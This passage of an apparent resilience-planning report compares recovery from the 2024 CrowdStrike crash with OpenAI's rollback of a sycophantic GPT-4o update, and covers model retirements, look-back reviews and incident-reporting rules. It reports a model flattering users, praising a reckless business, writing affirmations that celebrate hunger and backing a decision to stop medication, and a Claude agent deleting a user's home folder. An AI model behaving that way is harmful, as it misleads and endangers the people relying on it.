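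- **A repair order.** Technicians need to know which computers the most important services depend on, and they need that list on paper or on a machine that still works.

An estimate for the insurer shows how much these advantages matter. If all 40,000 of its computers crash and each repair takes 15 minutes, the work takes 10,000 staff-hours. With 200 technicians on 12-hour shifts, the insurer has 2,400 staff-hours a day and needs a little over four days. The table changes one assumption at a time.

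| Assumption | Staff-hours | Days for 200 technicians |
|---|---|---|
| All 40,000 computers at 15 minutes each | 10,000 | 4.2 |
| Only the 12,000 computers that were on at 05:09 in London | 3,000 | 1.3 |
| Slow key retrieval adds 5 minutes to each repair | 13,333 | 5.6 |
| 16,000 computers are in staff homes and take 30 minutes each by telephone | 14,000 | 5.8 |
| Each technician repairs three neighbouring computers at once | 3,333 | 1.4 |

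The last row assumes that most of the 15 minutes is waiting time, which is plausible with several USB sticks and a row of desks but not when staff are at home. None of the rows includes travel or the hours spent finding out what had happened. Every row also assumes 200 trained technicians, though outside help may be scarce when thousands of other organisations need it too. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers, according to SecurityWeek (2024), but 8.5 million devices had crashed.

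At 15 minutes per computer, the 200 technicians repair 800 computers an hour. If 3,000 of the computers belong to claims handlers and the insurer repairs those first, the handlers can be back at work in under four hours. If technicians work through the buildings floor by floor, only about a quarter of the handlers will have working computers after the first day, and the last may wait until the fifth day.

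That order also affects how long customers face delays. Suppose the handlers can work 10% faster than usual once their computers work again. They would clear a backlog of half a day's claims in about five working days, but four days' claims would take 40, so policyholders would notice the effects for about two months after a four-day repair.

### Repairing computers remotely

Microsoft's main answer to this problem is quick machine recovery, announced in November 2024. According to Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery*, a Windows 11 computer that repeatedly fails to start enters the recovery environment, connects to the internet and searches Windows Update for a fix. If it finds one, it installs the fix and restarts. If the restart fails, the process begins again.

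The feature is on by default for home computers but off for company-managed ones, and companies were the main victims in July 2024. IT-Administrator's *Quick Machine Recovery für Windows Server 2025* (2026) reports that the feature reached Windows Server 2025 with the October 2026 update, also off by default. Companies may have good reason to leave it off, since it lets an outside supplier change their servers automatically.

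Turning on Quick Machine Recovery does not guarantee a repair. The recovery environment can connect by cable or by Wi-Fi with an ordinary password, but not through the individual sign-ins common on company Wi-Fi. Microsoft also has to publish a fix for the particular fault. Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, notes that the feature cannot return a computer to an earlier state, and expects that BitLocker will often still require someone to deal with individual machines. In July 2024, Microsoft would have had to prepare and test a fix that deleted another company's file, which could have taken hours but would probably still have been much faster than visiting every computer.

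Companies that manage updates through Microsoft's Autopatch service must approve each recovery fix by default, but they can choose automatic approval, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft gives admins one policy to manage Windows patches and fixes* (2026). Autopatch's report on computers that failed to start stays empty until a serious failure occurs, so an empty report does not prove that the recovery feature will work. Microsoft offers a test mode that simulates a crash, but only on computers enrolled in its programme for trying early versions of Windows.

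The recovery environment can fail too. Windows Central's *Windows 10 has been open to a severe recovery bug* (2026) reports that an October 2025 update stopped the recovery environment from starting on Windows 10, and Microsoft fixed the problem only on 3 March 2026. Windows 11 had the same problem at about the same time, and Microsoft released an emergency fix. Until that fix arrived, an affected computer could not have used quick machine recovery if another update had stopped Windows from starting.

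Microsoft is adding Cloud Rebuild for computers that no fix can repair. *Microsoft announces new Cloud Rebuild recovery feature for Windows 11* (Bowden, 2026) describes it as a way to reinstall Windows and its drivers over the internet without a USB stick, even when Windows cannot start. *Windows 11 Adds Cloud Rebuild To Rescue Bricked Computers* (Harper, 2026) reported that it was available in a preview update in early November 2026. Reinstalling Windows is more drastic than deleting one file, and files stored only on the computer might be lost.

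Healthcare Brew reports that CrowdStrike also improved its sensor's ability to recover by itself. The sensor now detects repeated crashes and automatically starts the computer in safe mode. This could work without Microsoft's help, but it depends on the sensor detecting the problem before the computer crashes again.

There seems to be no public account of any of these tools repairing large numbers of computers after a real failure, though two Windows faults in 2026 could have been opportunities to use them. In January, some computers could not start after a security update, and PC Gamer's *Windows 11 appears to have a boot failure bug* (2026) quotes Microsoft's warning that its partial fix would not repair those already affected. Later in the year, Windows 11 updates clashed with an old driver for burning CDs and DVDs, and some computers restarted repeatedly. Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11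 lockouts being caused by legacy optical disc driver, says Microsoft* describes a workaround in which users opened the recovery environment, typed a command to rename the driver file and, if BitLocker was on, entered the recovery key. CrowdStrike's customers had followed much the same steps in 2024. Both faults affected only computers with particular problems or old software, so they are weak evidence of how the new tools would perform in a mass failure.

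Quick machine recovery could still save the insurer a great deal of work. If it repaired 28,000 of the insurer's 40,000 computers, technicians would need 3,000 staff-hours to repair the other 12,000 and would finish in little more than a day. For this to work, the insurer would have to turn the feature on beforehand, make sure its computers could connect from the recovery environment, and have someone with a working computer ready to approve the fix.

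## Rolling back a hosted AI model

OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update by replacing the faulty model on its own servers, so technicians did not have to repair users' machines with USB sticks or recovery keys. ChatGPT users got the earlier version back without doing anything. The replacement still took about a day, and it could not change what people had already done on the model's advice.

### From Sunday's new prompt to Tuesday's rollback

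OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By the next day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that the new version "glazes too much" (flatters too much) and said a fix was coming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). He also said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, so he seems to have seen the flattery as a flaw in an otherwise good release.

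Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt. Such an edit can take effect almost immediately, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that prompting alone could not remove the flattery because training had built it into the weights. OpenAI's account fits his argument, since the company says the new prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, but it still replaced the model.

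The new prompt presumably helped only people using ChatGPT itself. Business software supplies its own instructions, so a company that used the alias chatgpt-4o-latest would have had to wait for the rollback or move to another model.

OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday 28 April. On Tuesday Altman posted that it was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, "hopefully later today" (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025). He did not explain the order. Free users were probably the larger group, so moving them first would have ended most of the exposure to the faulty update soonest. Any trouble with the restored version would also have appeared before it reached paying users.

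### Why a change on the provider's own servers takes a day

OpenAI says it needed the 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. It gives no further detail, but such a delay is unsurprising given how providers usually replace large models. The weights fill the memory of several specialised chips, and a provider runs many groups of these chips, each with a complete copy of the model. To change the version, the provider stops sending new requests to a group, lets it finish its current answers, loads the other weights, checks the result and puts the group back into service. The remaining groups handle its traffic meanwhile.

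The pace therefore depends on spare capacity. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 copies of a model, needs 950 of them for normal traffic and takes an hour to switch each one. It can switch 50 at a time, so the rollback takes 20 hours. With 200 spare copies, it would take five hours. Switching all 1,000 together would take an hour, but nobody could use the service in that time, and 1,000 copies starting at once might overload a system they share, as happened at Google in June 2025.

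A rollback is also a release. The old version has to work with software that may have changed since the provider last ran it, which is a good reason to restore it in stages. For part of that Tuesday, some ChatGPT users had the old version while others still had the sycophantic one, so users could have sent OpenAI conflicting but accurate reports.

Deciding to roll back a change can take longer than the rollback itself. According to its release notes, OpenAI changed how long GPT-5.2 Thinking, a ChatGPT model, worked on an answer on 10 January 2026. It meant to shorten the Standard and Light settings but also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. Changing a setting back is presumably far less work than reloading a model, so most of the 25 days must have passed before anyone at OpenAI acted on the error. OpenAI was quicker in June 2025, when it withdrew a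 version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. Its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, which probably mark text that may break the company's rules.

### What a rollback depends on

OpenAI could return to the previous GPT-4o because it still had that version and had been running it a few days earlier. Its customers have less control over a rollback. The example insurer can roll back its own change by restoring the old pinned version's name in its software, but only while the provider still offers that version. If the fault lies in the provider's servers and the weights have not changed, as in Anthropic's three faults of 2025, the insurer has no older version to switch back to.

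The old version also needs chips. Providers withdraw old models partly to free chips for new ones. When GPT-4o returned to ChatGPT in August 2025, Altman limited another old model, GPT-4.5, to the most expensive personal plan because it used so many chips. If a provider had already given most of a model's chips to its successor, and all its customers wanted the old version on the same day, it would need time to move the chips back.

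A rollback also requires an acceptable earlier version. Fortune reported that Altman wrote that "the last couple" of GPT-4o updates had made the model too sycophantic, so the version OpenAI restored may have shared some of the fault. OpenAI described it as more balanced, which may be the most that a company can promise from a rollback. The rollback also removed the update's improvements in saving memories and solving science and mathematics problems.

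For the insurer, a known good point includes the prompt and settings it used with the old version, because a prompt adjusted for the new version may work badly with the old one. OpenAI let customers store reusable prompts on its platform, but its list of planned shutdowns includes both that service and its evaluation tool, with a closing date of 30 November 2026. OpenAI advises customers to move their prompts into their own software. A customer that kept its only copies of its prompts and test claims on OpenAI's platform could lose the means to return to the old version and to check whether doing so had helped.

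Vendors sometimes repair a release instead of withdrawing it. In July 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol together with a redesigned desktop app, and users complained that features were missing and that they used up their allowances quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* reports that the company reset usage limits twice in one day, changed default settings and promised to bring chats and projects back to the sidebar a week later. Rolling back the whole release would also have removed the parts that worked.

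A rollback is also faster if someone can make it in one place. If the model's name appears in 15 of the insurer's programs, developers have to find and change all 15. A gateway, a program that sits between a company's software and its model providers, can redirect every request after a single edit. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* recommends gateways but warns that they typically switch providers when a request returns an error, and that a worse answer still counts as a success. A person would have to make the switch after a behaviour regression.

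The gateway is also a vendor component, so the insurer would need a way to roll it back. On 21 October 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a popular gateway, that stole users' credentials. It was the second such attack that year.

Tech Trenches also describes a way to avoid faults in a provider's servers. Several cloud platforms sell the same Claude models, and two of Anthropic's three faults in 2025 never reached Amazon's Bedrock. A customer that had already tested both Anthropic's own service and Bedrock could have moved its requests to Bedrock without changing the model.

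### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and conversations begun with the old model opened in the new one. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that OpenAI gave users no notice period. Many users objected, and the day after the launch Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could choose it.

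For the users who complained in August, GPT-5 was the faulty update. OpenAI (2026) later described them as a subset of Plus and Pro users who needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and who preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Other users had complained in April that GPT-4o flattered them, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes it as known for pleasing people. Shortly before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Restoring it therefore carried some risk, though Willison's post also raises the concern that people who relied on it for personal advice could suffer from losing it without warning.

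The insurer could face a mild form of this problem. Handlers used to the old summaries may ask for them back even if the new version makes fewer mistakes, so error counts are a better basis than complaint counts for deciding whether to roll back.

GPT-4o then left different products on different dates.

| Where customers used GPT-4o | End of access |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
| The API alias chatgpt-4o-latest | 16 February 2026 |
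| Standard deployments on Microsoft's Azure cloud | 31 March 2026 |
| Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular job) belonging to business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| The last pinned versions in OpenAI's API | Due on 14 January 2027 |

The first date applied only to ChatGPT, which was easy to miss. Patel (2026), an Azure customer worried that live software would stop working, asked on a Microsoft forum which date applied. VentureBeat (2025) gives the date for the alias, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives the date for Custom GPTs, which OpenAI moved automatically to newer models. Someone who opened a Custom GPT after 3 April got answers from a different model without having changed anything.

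The length of notice varied too. In August 2025 Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and OpenAI later gave 15 days. It justified the removal partly on the grounds that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though that could have been several hundred thousand people if the share applied to all ChatGPT users.

OpenAI's API policy requires at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster withdrawal. Its notice for the last GPT-4o versions, dated 14 October 2026, gave three months. OpenAI gives no reason in its list of model shutdowns, and a developer complained on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came without the required notice. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

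Short notice matters because, by the earlier estimate, the insurer needs about 12 days of grading to find out that it wants to go back. If it still used GPT-4o and switched to a new model on 2 January 2027, it would find out just as OpenAI shut the old version down. It would have to switch before Christmas to have even a week or so to go back after finding out.

Anthropic guarantees 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026), so a customer has time for a trial of that length only by starting promptly. The time between a model's release and retirement is also short. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that OpenAI generally withdraws models two generations old to free computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July 2026, is due to leave ChatGPT on 23 December, and its users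 are already objecting.

### Where the faulty copy runs

Reversing the GPT-4o update was quicker than recovering from the CrowdStrike crash, mainly because of where the faulty copies were. Some AI models don't run on the provider's servers, so the table adds a model installed on the insurer's own computers.

| | Computers crashed by CrowdStrike's file | GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers | A faulty model installed on the insurer's 40,000 computers |
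|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Customers' technicians, and some staff at home | OpenAI | The insurer's IT department |
| How many actions | Often one manual repair per computer | One decision, then a replacement in stages | One instruction to all computers, then a download on each |
| Time | Nearly 11 days for 99% of sensors | About 24 hours | Hours for connected computers, days or weeks for the rest |
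| What is left behind | Backlogs and unsaved work | Decisions, saved memories and text | Decisions and text, and some computers still running the faulty version |

The insurer has to repair the installed model one machine at a time, like other software on endpoints. This is easier than recovering from the crash because a computer with a bad model still starts and connects to the network. But if the model's file is 4 gigabytes, the insurer has to distribute 160 terabytes in total, and a laptop that is switched off will keep the faulty version until someone turns it on.

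Claude Code is partly a case of this kind, because the program runs on the user's computer but the model does not. On 20 April 2026, with version 2.1.116, Anthropic finished fixing the faults caused by the three changes. Users who had not installed that version may still have had some of the faults. The changes also affected Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, so companies that had built products with it may have had to update those products too.

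In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI cannot withdraw a faulty copy from a customer's servers, but running the model locally also protects the customer from having a good copy replaced overnight.

### What a rollback leaves in place

Restoring the old version of a model changes only its later answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) describes a Reddit user who said that the sycophantic version of ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine. The rollback could not reverse that decision, and OpenAI had no obvious way to know which users had acted on bad advice.

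Some of the faulty version's output may also have influenced the version that replaced it. The April update changed when GPT-4o saved memories about a user. If the updated model saved a note that a user was a visionary founder, the restored model could have read that note in May. A long conversation has the same effect, because the restored model receives the faulty version's flattering replies along with the next question.

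Rolling back a model also leaves its effects on code and files in place. A program that a faulty model wrote keeps its bugs until a programmer finds them. When a Claude agent deleted Sebastien Guillemot's home folder, changing the model could not have restored it. Tom's Hardware reports that he recovered most of his data from his code's version history, session logs and other records, although he had no daily backup.

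The insurer's faulty summaries would stay in its claim files. Handlers might already have used them to pay or refuse claims, and staff might have copied sentences into letters. If the software gives the model a claim's earlier summaries when it writes the next one, the restored version could repeat a wrong date that it would not have produced on its own.

### The insurer's look-back review

If the insurer detects the fall from 90% to 87% after 12 days and returns to the old version the same day, the faulty version will have written 240,000 summaries. About 31,200 of them will be wrong, 7,200 more than under the old version. Each day of delay would add about 600 extra errors. A rollback as slow as OpenAI's would bring the extra errors to 7,800.

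The insurer cannot search for the 7,200 directly, because an error caused by the update looks the same as one the old version would have made. Checking every summary against its claim file, at ten minutes each, would take 40,000 staff-hours, or more than ten weeks for 100 people.

The easiest evidence to get is the grading staff have already done. During the 12 days, they graded 1,800 summaries and found about 234 wrong, compared with the 180 expected from the old version. If the 54 extra errors all concern claims involving two vehicles, which make up a tenth of the total, about 72 of the 180 graded summaries of those claims will be wrong. That 40% error rate would be hard to miss, and the insurer could then start its review with the 24,000 summaries of two-vehicle claims.

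If the errors show no such pattern, the insurer can have the restored version summarise all 240,000 claims again. Software should then compare facts such as dates, amounts and policy numbers, because two correct summaries will rarely use the same words. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a fixed test set, that exactly one version is right on 6% of claims, or 14,400. A net loss of 7,200 means the faulty version is wrong on 10,800 of these and the restored version on 3,600.

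The insurer can also start with the decisions that matter most, such as refusals and large payments. If 15,000 of the claims fell into this group, then at the same rates the two versions would disagree on 900 of them, and the faulty version would be wrong on 675.

| What staff read | Summaries | Staff-hours | Wrong summaries among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 240,000 | 40,000 | 31,200 |
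| Two-vehicle claims, if all the extra errors are there | 24,000 | 4,000 | 9,600 |
| Claims on which the two versions disagree | 14,400 | 2,400 | 10,800 |
| Disagreements on refusals and large payments | 900 | 150 | 675 |

Fifty people could read the 14,400 disagreements in about six and a half working days. The real figure would probably be higher, because some apparent disagreements would turn out to be harmless. The comparison also misses the 20,400 claims that both versions got wrong. The update didn't cause those errors, but a policyholder whose claim the insurer wrongly refused has the same grievance whichever version caused the refusal.

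Rerunning the claims requires the old version, which is another reason to switch well before its shutdown date. In October 2026 someone on OpenAI's forum was looking for archived outputs of GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613, a retired model. Once a provider has withdrawn a version, other people's records may be the only evidence of what it produced.

### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

The review depends on records that the insurer made while the faulty version was running. For every summary, it needs:

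- the time, and the exact version name that the provider returned with the answer, since the insurer's software may have sent only an alias;
- the prompt and settings, including how long the model could reason;
- the text of the claim file as the model received it, because handlers add to the file afterwards;
- the summary as the model wrote it, and any corrections the handler made;
- the decision, payment and letters that followed.

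The version name in a log is not always enough to identify the affected outputs. AI Central points out that some of OpenAI's names describe a level of capability rather than a fixed set of weights, so two versions can appear in a log under one name. In Anthropic's routing error of August 2025, the misrouted requests carried the same model name as the rest. The insurer could have used the time of each summary to narrow the search, but its own log would not have shown which requests had gone to the wrong servers.

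Storage would cost little. If each claim file contains 50 kilobytes of text, a year of inputs takes up about 365 gigabytes. Privacy is a harder constraint, because claim files contain medical and financial details that the insurer should not keep longer than it needs. But it has to keep them long enough for a slow fault to be discovered. Anthropic told customers about the routing error 35 days after it began. An insurer that deleted its inputs after 30 days would by then have lost the inputs for 100,000 summaries from the first five days.

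When the review finds a wrong summary, someone still has to check whether it changed the decision on the claim. If one in 20 of the 10,800 had done so, the insurer would have 540 claims to reopen. Money paid by mistake may be hard to get back. The insurer should probably start with the people it underpaid or refused, because many of them will have accepted the decision and see no reason to complain.

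## What post-incident reports tell a scenario writer, and what they leave out

The insurer's own records can show which summaries a faulty model wrote, but usually only the provider can explain what went wrong with the model and when. Post-incident reports are therefore the main source for a realistic scenario. But companies write these reports about their own mistakes, often before they have finished investigating. CrowdStrike and OpenAI each published two accounts of one of its own failures, and in both cases the second account shows what was missing from the first.

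### CrowdStrike's two accounts

CrowdStrike published its preliminary review on 24 July 2024, five days after the crash. The review gave the times of the update's release and withdrawal and said that "a bug in the Content Validator" had let a faulty file through. It also said that the material shipped with the sensor had not triggered the event. A reader in July could reasonably have concluded that the sensor was sound and that one bad file had caused the crash.

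The root cause analysis of 6 August located the mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values in the sensor's own code, which customers had been running since as early as February. The validator's error was only one of its six findings. CrowdStrike's July statement was literally true, because the new file did trigger the crash, but a customer relying on it would have looked for the weakness in the wrong place.

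In July CrowdStrike wrote that its four earlier releases of this kind "performed as expected in production". In August it explained that none of them had used the last field. It also gave dates for most of its repairs and published part of a crash dump, the record of memory that Windows saves when it crashes. The dump shows the bad read, and it is strong evidence because it doesn't rest on the company's word alone. Customers with crashed computers had their own dumps, and Microsoft had already published a separate analysis.

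The preliminary review is still useful alongside the later document because only it gives CrowdStrike's reasons for trusting the July file, which were the March stress test, confidence in the validator and the success of the earlier releases. Those reasons are more useful than the crash dump for an exercise in which players argue about whether to accept an update.

Summaries can mislead too. CrowdStrike's sensor supplied one value too few, but the company wrote on its guidance hub that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, which makes the file sound too long. A scenario based on that summary would feature a malformed file, and players would expect the vendor's checks to catch it.

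### OpenAI's two posts

OpenAI's first post about the GPT-4o update appeared on 29 April 2025, according to a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI gave only one cause, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It dated the rollout only to "last week" and did not describe its tests or mention the testers who had felt uneasy. Much of the post was about future features, such as a choice of default personalities, and Willison called it "relatively thin".

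Three days later OpenAI published a much longer post, with a timeline, a description of how it reviews models and an admission that it had launched the update despite its testers' doubts. Willison compared the longer post to a good outage postmortem.

OpenAI was less certain about the cause in its longer post. It now listed user ratings as one of several changes that "may have played a part", and called this an early assessment. CrowdStrike, by contrast, was more certain in its second account than in its first. An engineer can find a programming error in the code and reproduce it, but to prove which training change made a model flatter people, OpenAI would probably have had to retrain it without each change in turn. Players in an AI scenario should not expect the provider to identify a definite cause within a week.

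CrowdStrike announced in its first report that a fuller one would follow, but OpenAI made no such promise in its first post. A manager deciding on 30 April whether to keep using the model had only that post, which gave little detail, and no reason to wait for a fuller account.

### Seven things to extract

A scenario writer needs a sequence of events more than a summary. Seven items cover most of what a script requires: the trigger, the checks that failed, the spread, the first sign of trouble, the decision to reverse the update, the obstacles to recovery and the promised fixes. The writer first fills these in from every version of the vendor's account, then looks elsewhere for missing facts and notes who supplied them. The writer will have to invent whatever is still missing.

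The table does this for GPT-4o.

| Item | From OpenAI's two posts | Missing, or found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Several training changes combined, including a new signal from user ratings | The weight of each change |
| Failed checks | Evaluations and an A/B test looked good, and none of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly off | The scores, and the size and length of the A/B test |
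| Spread | Rollout in ChatGPT from 24 to 25 April | How many people used the new version, and whether business software using the alias chatgpt-4o-latest received it |
| First signal | Two days of monitoring, including user feedback. The problem was clear "by Sunday" | Sam Altman, the chief executive, had conceded the flattery in public by Saturday, according to The Decoder |
| Decision to reverse | New system prompt late on Sunday, full rollback from Monday | Who decided, and whether anyone proposed acting sooner |
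| Obstacles to recovery | The rollback took about 24 hours, to keep the service stable | What became of saved memories, and of people who had acted on the advice |
| Promised fixes | Sycophancy evaluations, launches blocked over behaviour, and announcements of even subtle updates | Deadlines |

The row on the first signal would probably make the best scene in an exercise. Altman's Saturday remark does not contradict OpenAI's account, because a company can know that its model flatters people before it decides the flattery is serious enough to withdraw the model. In between, someone senior knows about the fault but nobody has decided what to do. The insurer could be in that position for days.

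CrowdStrike's two reports cover the trigger, the checks and the fixes in detail, but neither explains how the company learned that computers were crashing. CrowdStrike reversed the update after 78 minutes, and its engineers may have known about the crashes after ten minutes or after seventy. The reports also omit the obstacles to recovery, which appear only in CrowdStrike's separate repair instructions. At 19:30 UTC on 19 July, chief executive George Kurtz told customers that the company had "deployed a fix". The fix was in place on CrowdStrike's servers, but many customers still had to repair their machines by hand.

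### Why vendors leave things out

Vendors choose their own measures and tend to pick what they can already count, such as CrowdStrike's share of sensors online. In its April 2026 report on Claude Code, Anthropic gave a figure for the loss of quality from only one of the three changes and did not estimate how many answers were worse. Anthropic was more open than CrowdStrike about what first signaled the problem, and credited users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

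Legal risk gives vendors another reason to say little. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2024), official responses under way in July 2024 included a call from leading members of the US House for Kurtz to testify, a Department of Transportation investigation into how an airline had handled the disruption, and an inquiry by Italy's data protection authority into effects on personal data. CrowdStrike wrote its root cause analysis while facing this scrutiny. By late October, the month Delta sued, CrowdStrike was using its hub to tell customers about its $4.0 billion in cash, its insurance, the limits on liability in its standard contract and its ability to "cover potential legal liabilities".

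A false statement could be costly in a lawsuit, so the two reports' precise claims about times, versions and code are probably reliable. A scenario writer should be more suspicious of what the reports leave out, because outsiders cannot tell whether lawyers removed anything.

Vendors leave some effects out of their reports simply because they can't observe them. CrowdStrike can see when a sensor connects but not whether a hospital postponed an operation, and OpenAI can see a conversation but not what the user did the next day.

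Bad outputs are the hardest to count, because someone has to define a bad answer and then grade a sample. OpenAI could have given the same prompts to the old and new versions and reported how often each endorsed a reckless plan, but neither of its posts contains such a figure. Anthropic came closer in 2025, when it published the share of requests that its routing error had sent to the wrong servers. That figure includes requests that still got good answers, but it would still be useful to the insurer, especially if the provider could list the requests.

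### Filling the gaps from outside

Other organisations supplied much of what CrowdStrike's reports lacked. Microsoft estimated the number of crashed devices, airlines and hospitals described the disruption, and a congressional hearing established how widely CrowdStrike had sent the file.

The examples of GPT-4o's bad answers come from users, since neither of OpenAI's posts quotes one. Willison reproduced a reply from Reddit in which the model called a joke business selling excrement on a stick "genius". The Reddit post's title claimed that the model had also advised investing $30,000. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder. The user asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and the model wrote them.

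These examples are the best available guide to what players should see on the page, but they don't show how often such answers occurred, because people share the most striking ones and some had set out to provoke them. The Reddit user also published the prompt, so others could test it on the faulty version until the rollback.

Outsiders can also be wrong about causes. Willison chose to believe that OpenAI's emergency fix included deleting the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", but he noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it. CrowdStrike denied on its hub that null bytes (zeros in the faulty file) had caused the crash. A mistaken theory like this belongs in an exercise, because staff will probably read one before the vendor's report.

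A scenario writer needs a later source to check whether a vendor made the fixes it promised, because few vendors publicly audit their own promises. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), published three months after the rollback, sets out to compare OpenAI's public statements with its observed actions.

### What the FCA learned from regulated firms

The FCA spoke to affected financial firms during the crash and after they had restored services, which gave it evidence that a vendor could not collect. It published its lessons on 31 October 2024, according to Reuters' *UK finance firms told to beef up buffers against CrowdStrike-like events* (2024). The effects varied between firms, no sector was affected more than the others, and consumers suffered little harm.

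The FCA describes what the better-prepared firms had done beforehand:

- They had mapped their important business services and the resources each one needed, so they knew what to restore first.
- They had tested severe but plausible scenarios, including some that hit several important services at once.
- They had mapped their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, in detail, so they quickly understood their exposure.
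- They had defined and tested their plans for communicating with customers and others.
- They already had ways to exchange information with suppliers, and their contracts set out who was responsible for what.

Firms also realized they needed contact lists that staff could use offline. Some considered buying computers with different operating systems, so that one fault could not stop all of them.

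Firms' notices to the FCA "varied extensively" in timing and completeness. The useful ones came promptly and explained the effect on the firm's important business services. Some affected firms also provided services that other regulated firms relied on, which spread the disruption. The insurer's payments could therefore stop for a day because a supplier's computers had crashed, even if its own were running. If the insurer handles claims for smaller insurers, it could also be the supplier whose crash disrupts others.

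The FCA gives no numbers, names no firms and does not explain how it established that preparation made the difference. It also has an interest in that conclusion, since it credits firms' success partly to following its own rules, which firms did not have to meet in full until March 2025. Firms that had mapped their services may have done better because they were better run in other ways. Even so, the advantages the FCA describes are specific and plausible, and no vendor's report covers them.

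The FCA also advises firms to test updates before deployment and consider releasing them to one group of users at a time. This advice is useful only where the vendor gives firms that control, which CrowdStrike did not do for its configuration files in July 2024.

### Duties to report a behaviour regression

No EU or UK rule in force in late 2026 appears to require an AI provider to report a behaviour regression as such. The EU comes closest with Article 73 of its AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists "significant drops in accuracy" and "unexpected system behaviour" among its examples of incidents or malfunctions.

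A provider has to report one only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and less time for deaths and disrupted infrastructure. Indirect harm can count, such as when a lender refuses someone a loan because a scoring system wrongly marked them as unreliable. But the Commission proposes that breaches of rights be reported only when the interference is significant and large-scale. A model that gets 3% more summaries wrong could therefore count as malfunctioning without the provider having to report it to any authority.

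The main high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, this year's amendments set them to take effect on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The bank still lists the guidance as a draft.

When the duty does apply, it could complicate a rollback. Before telling the authorities about an incident, a provider must not investigate it by altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Under the draft, these alterations include software updates and configuration changes. A provider that replaced a faulty model within the hour might need to preserve the old version and its logs.

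Since August 2025, a separate duty has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The draft guidance does not cover this duty. If the AI Office read "serious harm" as the draft does, serious psychological illness would count, so a repeat of the GPT-4o episode might be reportable if investigators could link it to such a case. A drop in the quality of claim summaries almost certainly would not be reportable.

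In the UK the duty to report falls on the insurer. Under Principle 11, which the FCA's *Operational resilience* page applies to operational incidents, firms must already tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to know. The FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) introduces more precise rules from 18 March 2027. These matter here because over 40% of incidents reported in 2025 involved third parties, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA confirms new incident reporting and third party rules*.

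The FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) defines operational incidents to include events that disrupt a firm's operations and affect the integrity of customers' data. Wrong claim summaries could fit that definition even though the model never stopped running. The insurer must report the incident if it reasonably believes that it risks intolerable harm to consumers from which they cannot easily recover, or threatens the soundness of firms or the stability of the market. The incident might not reach that level if the insurer repaid all 540 people after a few weeks, but it might if some of them were left without a habitable home.

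The insurer must report the incident as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of deciding that it meets a threshold. A reasonable belief that it does is enough to require a report, so the insurer could not safely wait for its look-back review to finish. Larger insurers will have to send updates and a final report after the initial one.

In the UK and the EU, the insurer's surest way to learn of a regression is through its contract with its provider, though rules in US states and other countries may differ. The FCA found that clear contracts helped firms get information during the CrowdStrike crash. The insurer could ask its provider for notice within a fixed number of hours, the start and end times of the fault, and the identifiers of the affected requests.

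## Writing and running the exercise scenario

An insurer that wants to rehearse a faulty AI update has to write most of the scenario itself. British politicians and regulators have discussed AI stress tests throughout 2026, but the tests they have described mainly cover attacks, market shocks and cloud outages.

### What authorities have asked for

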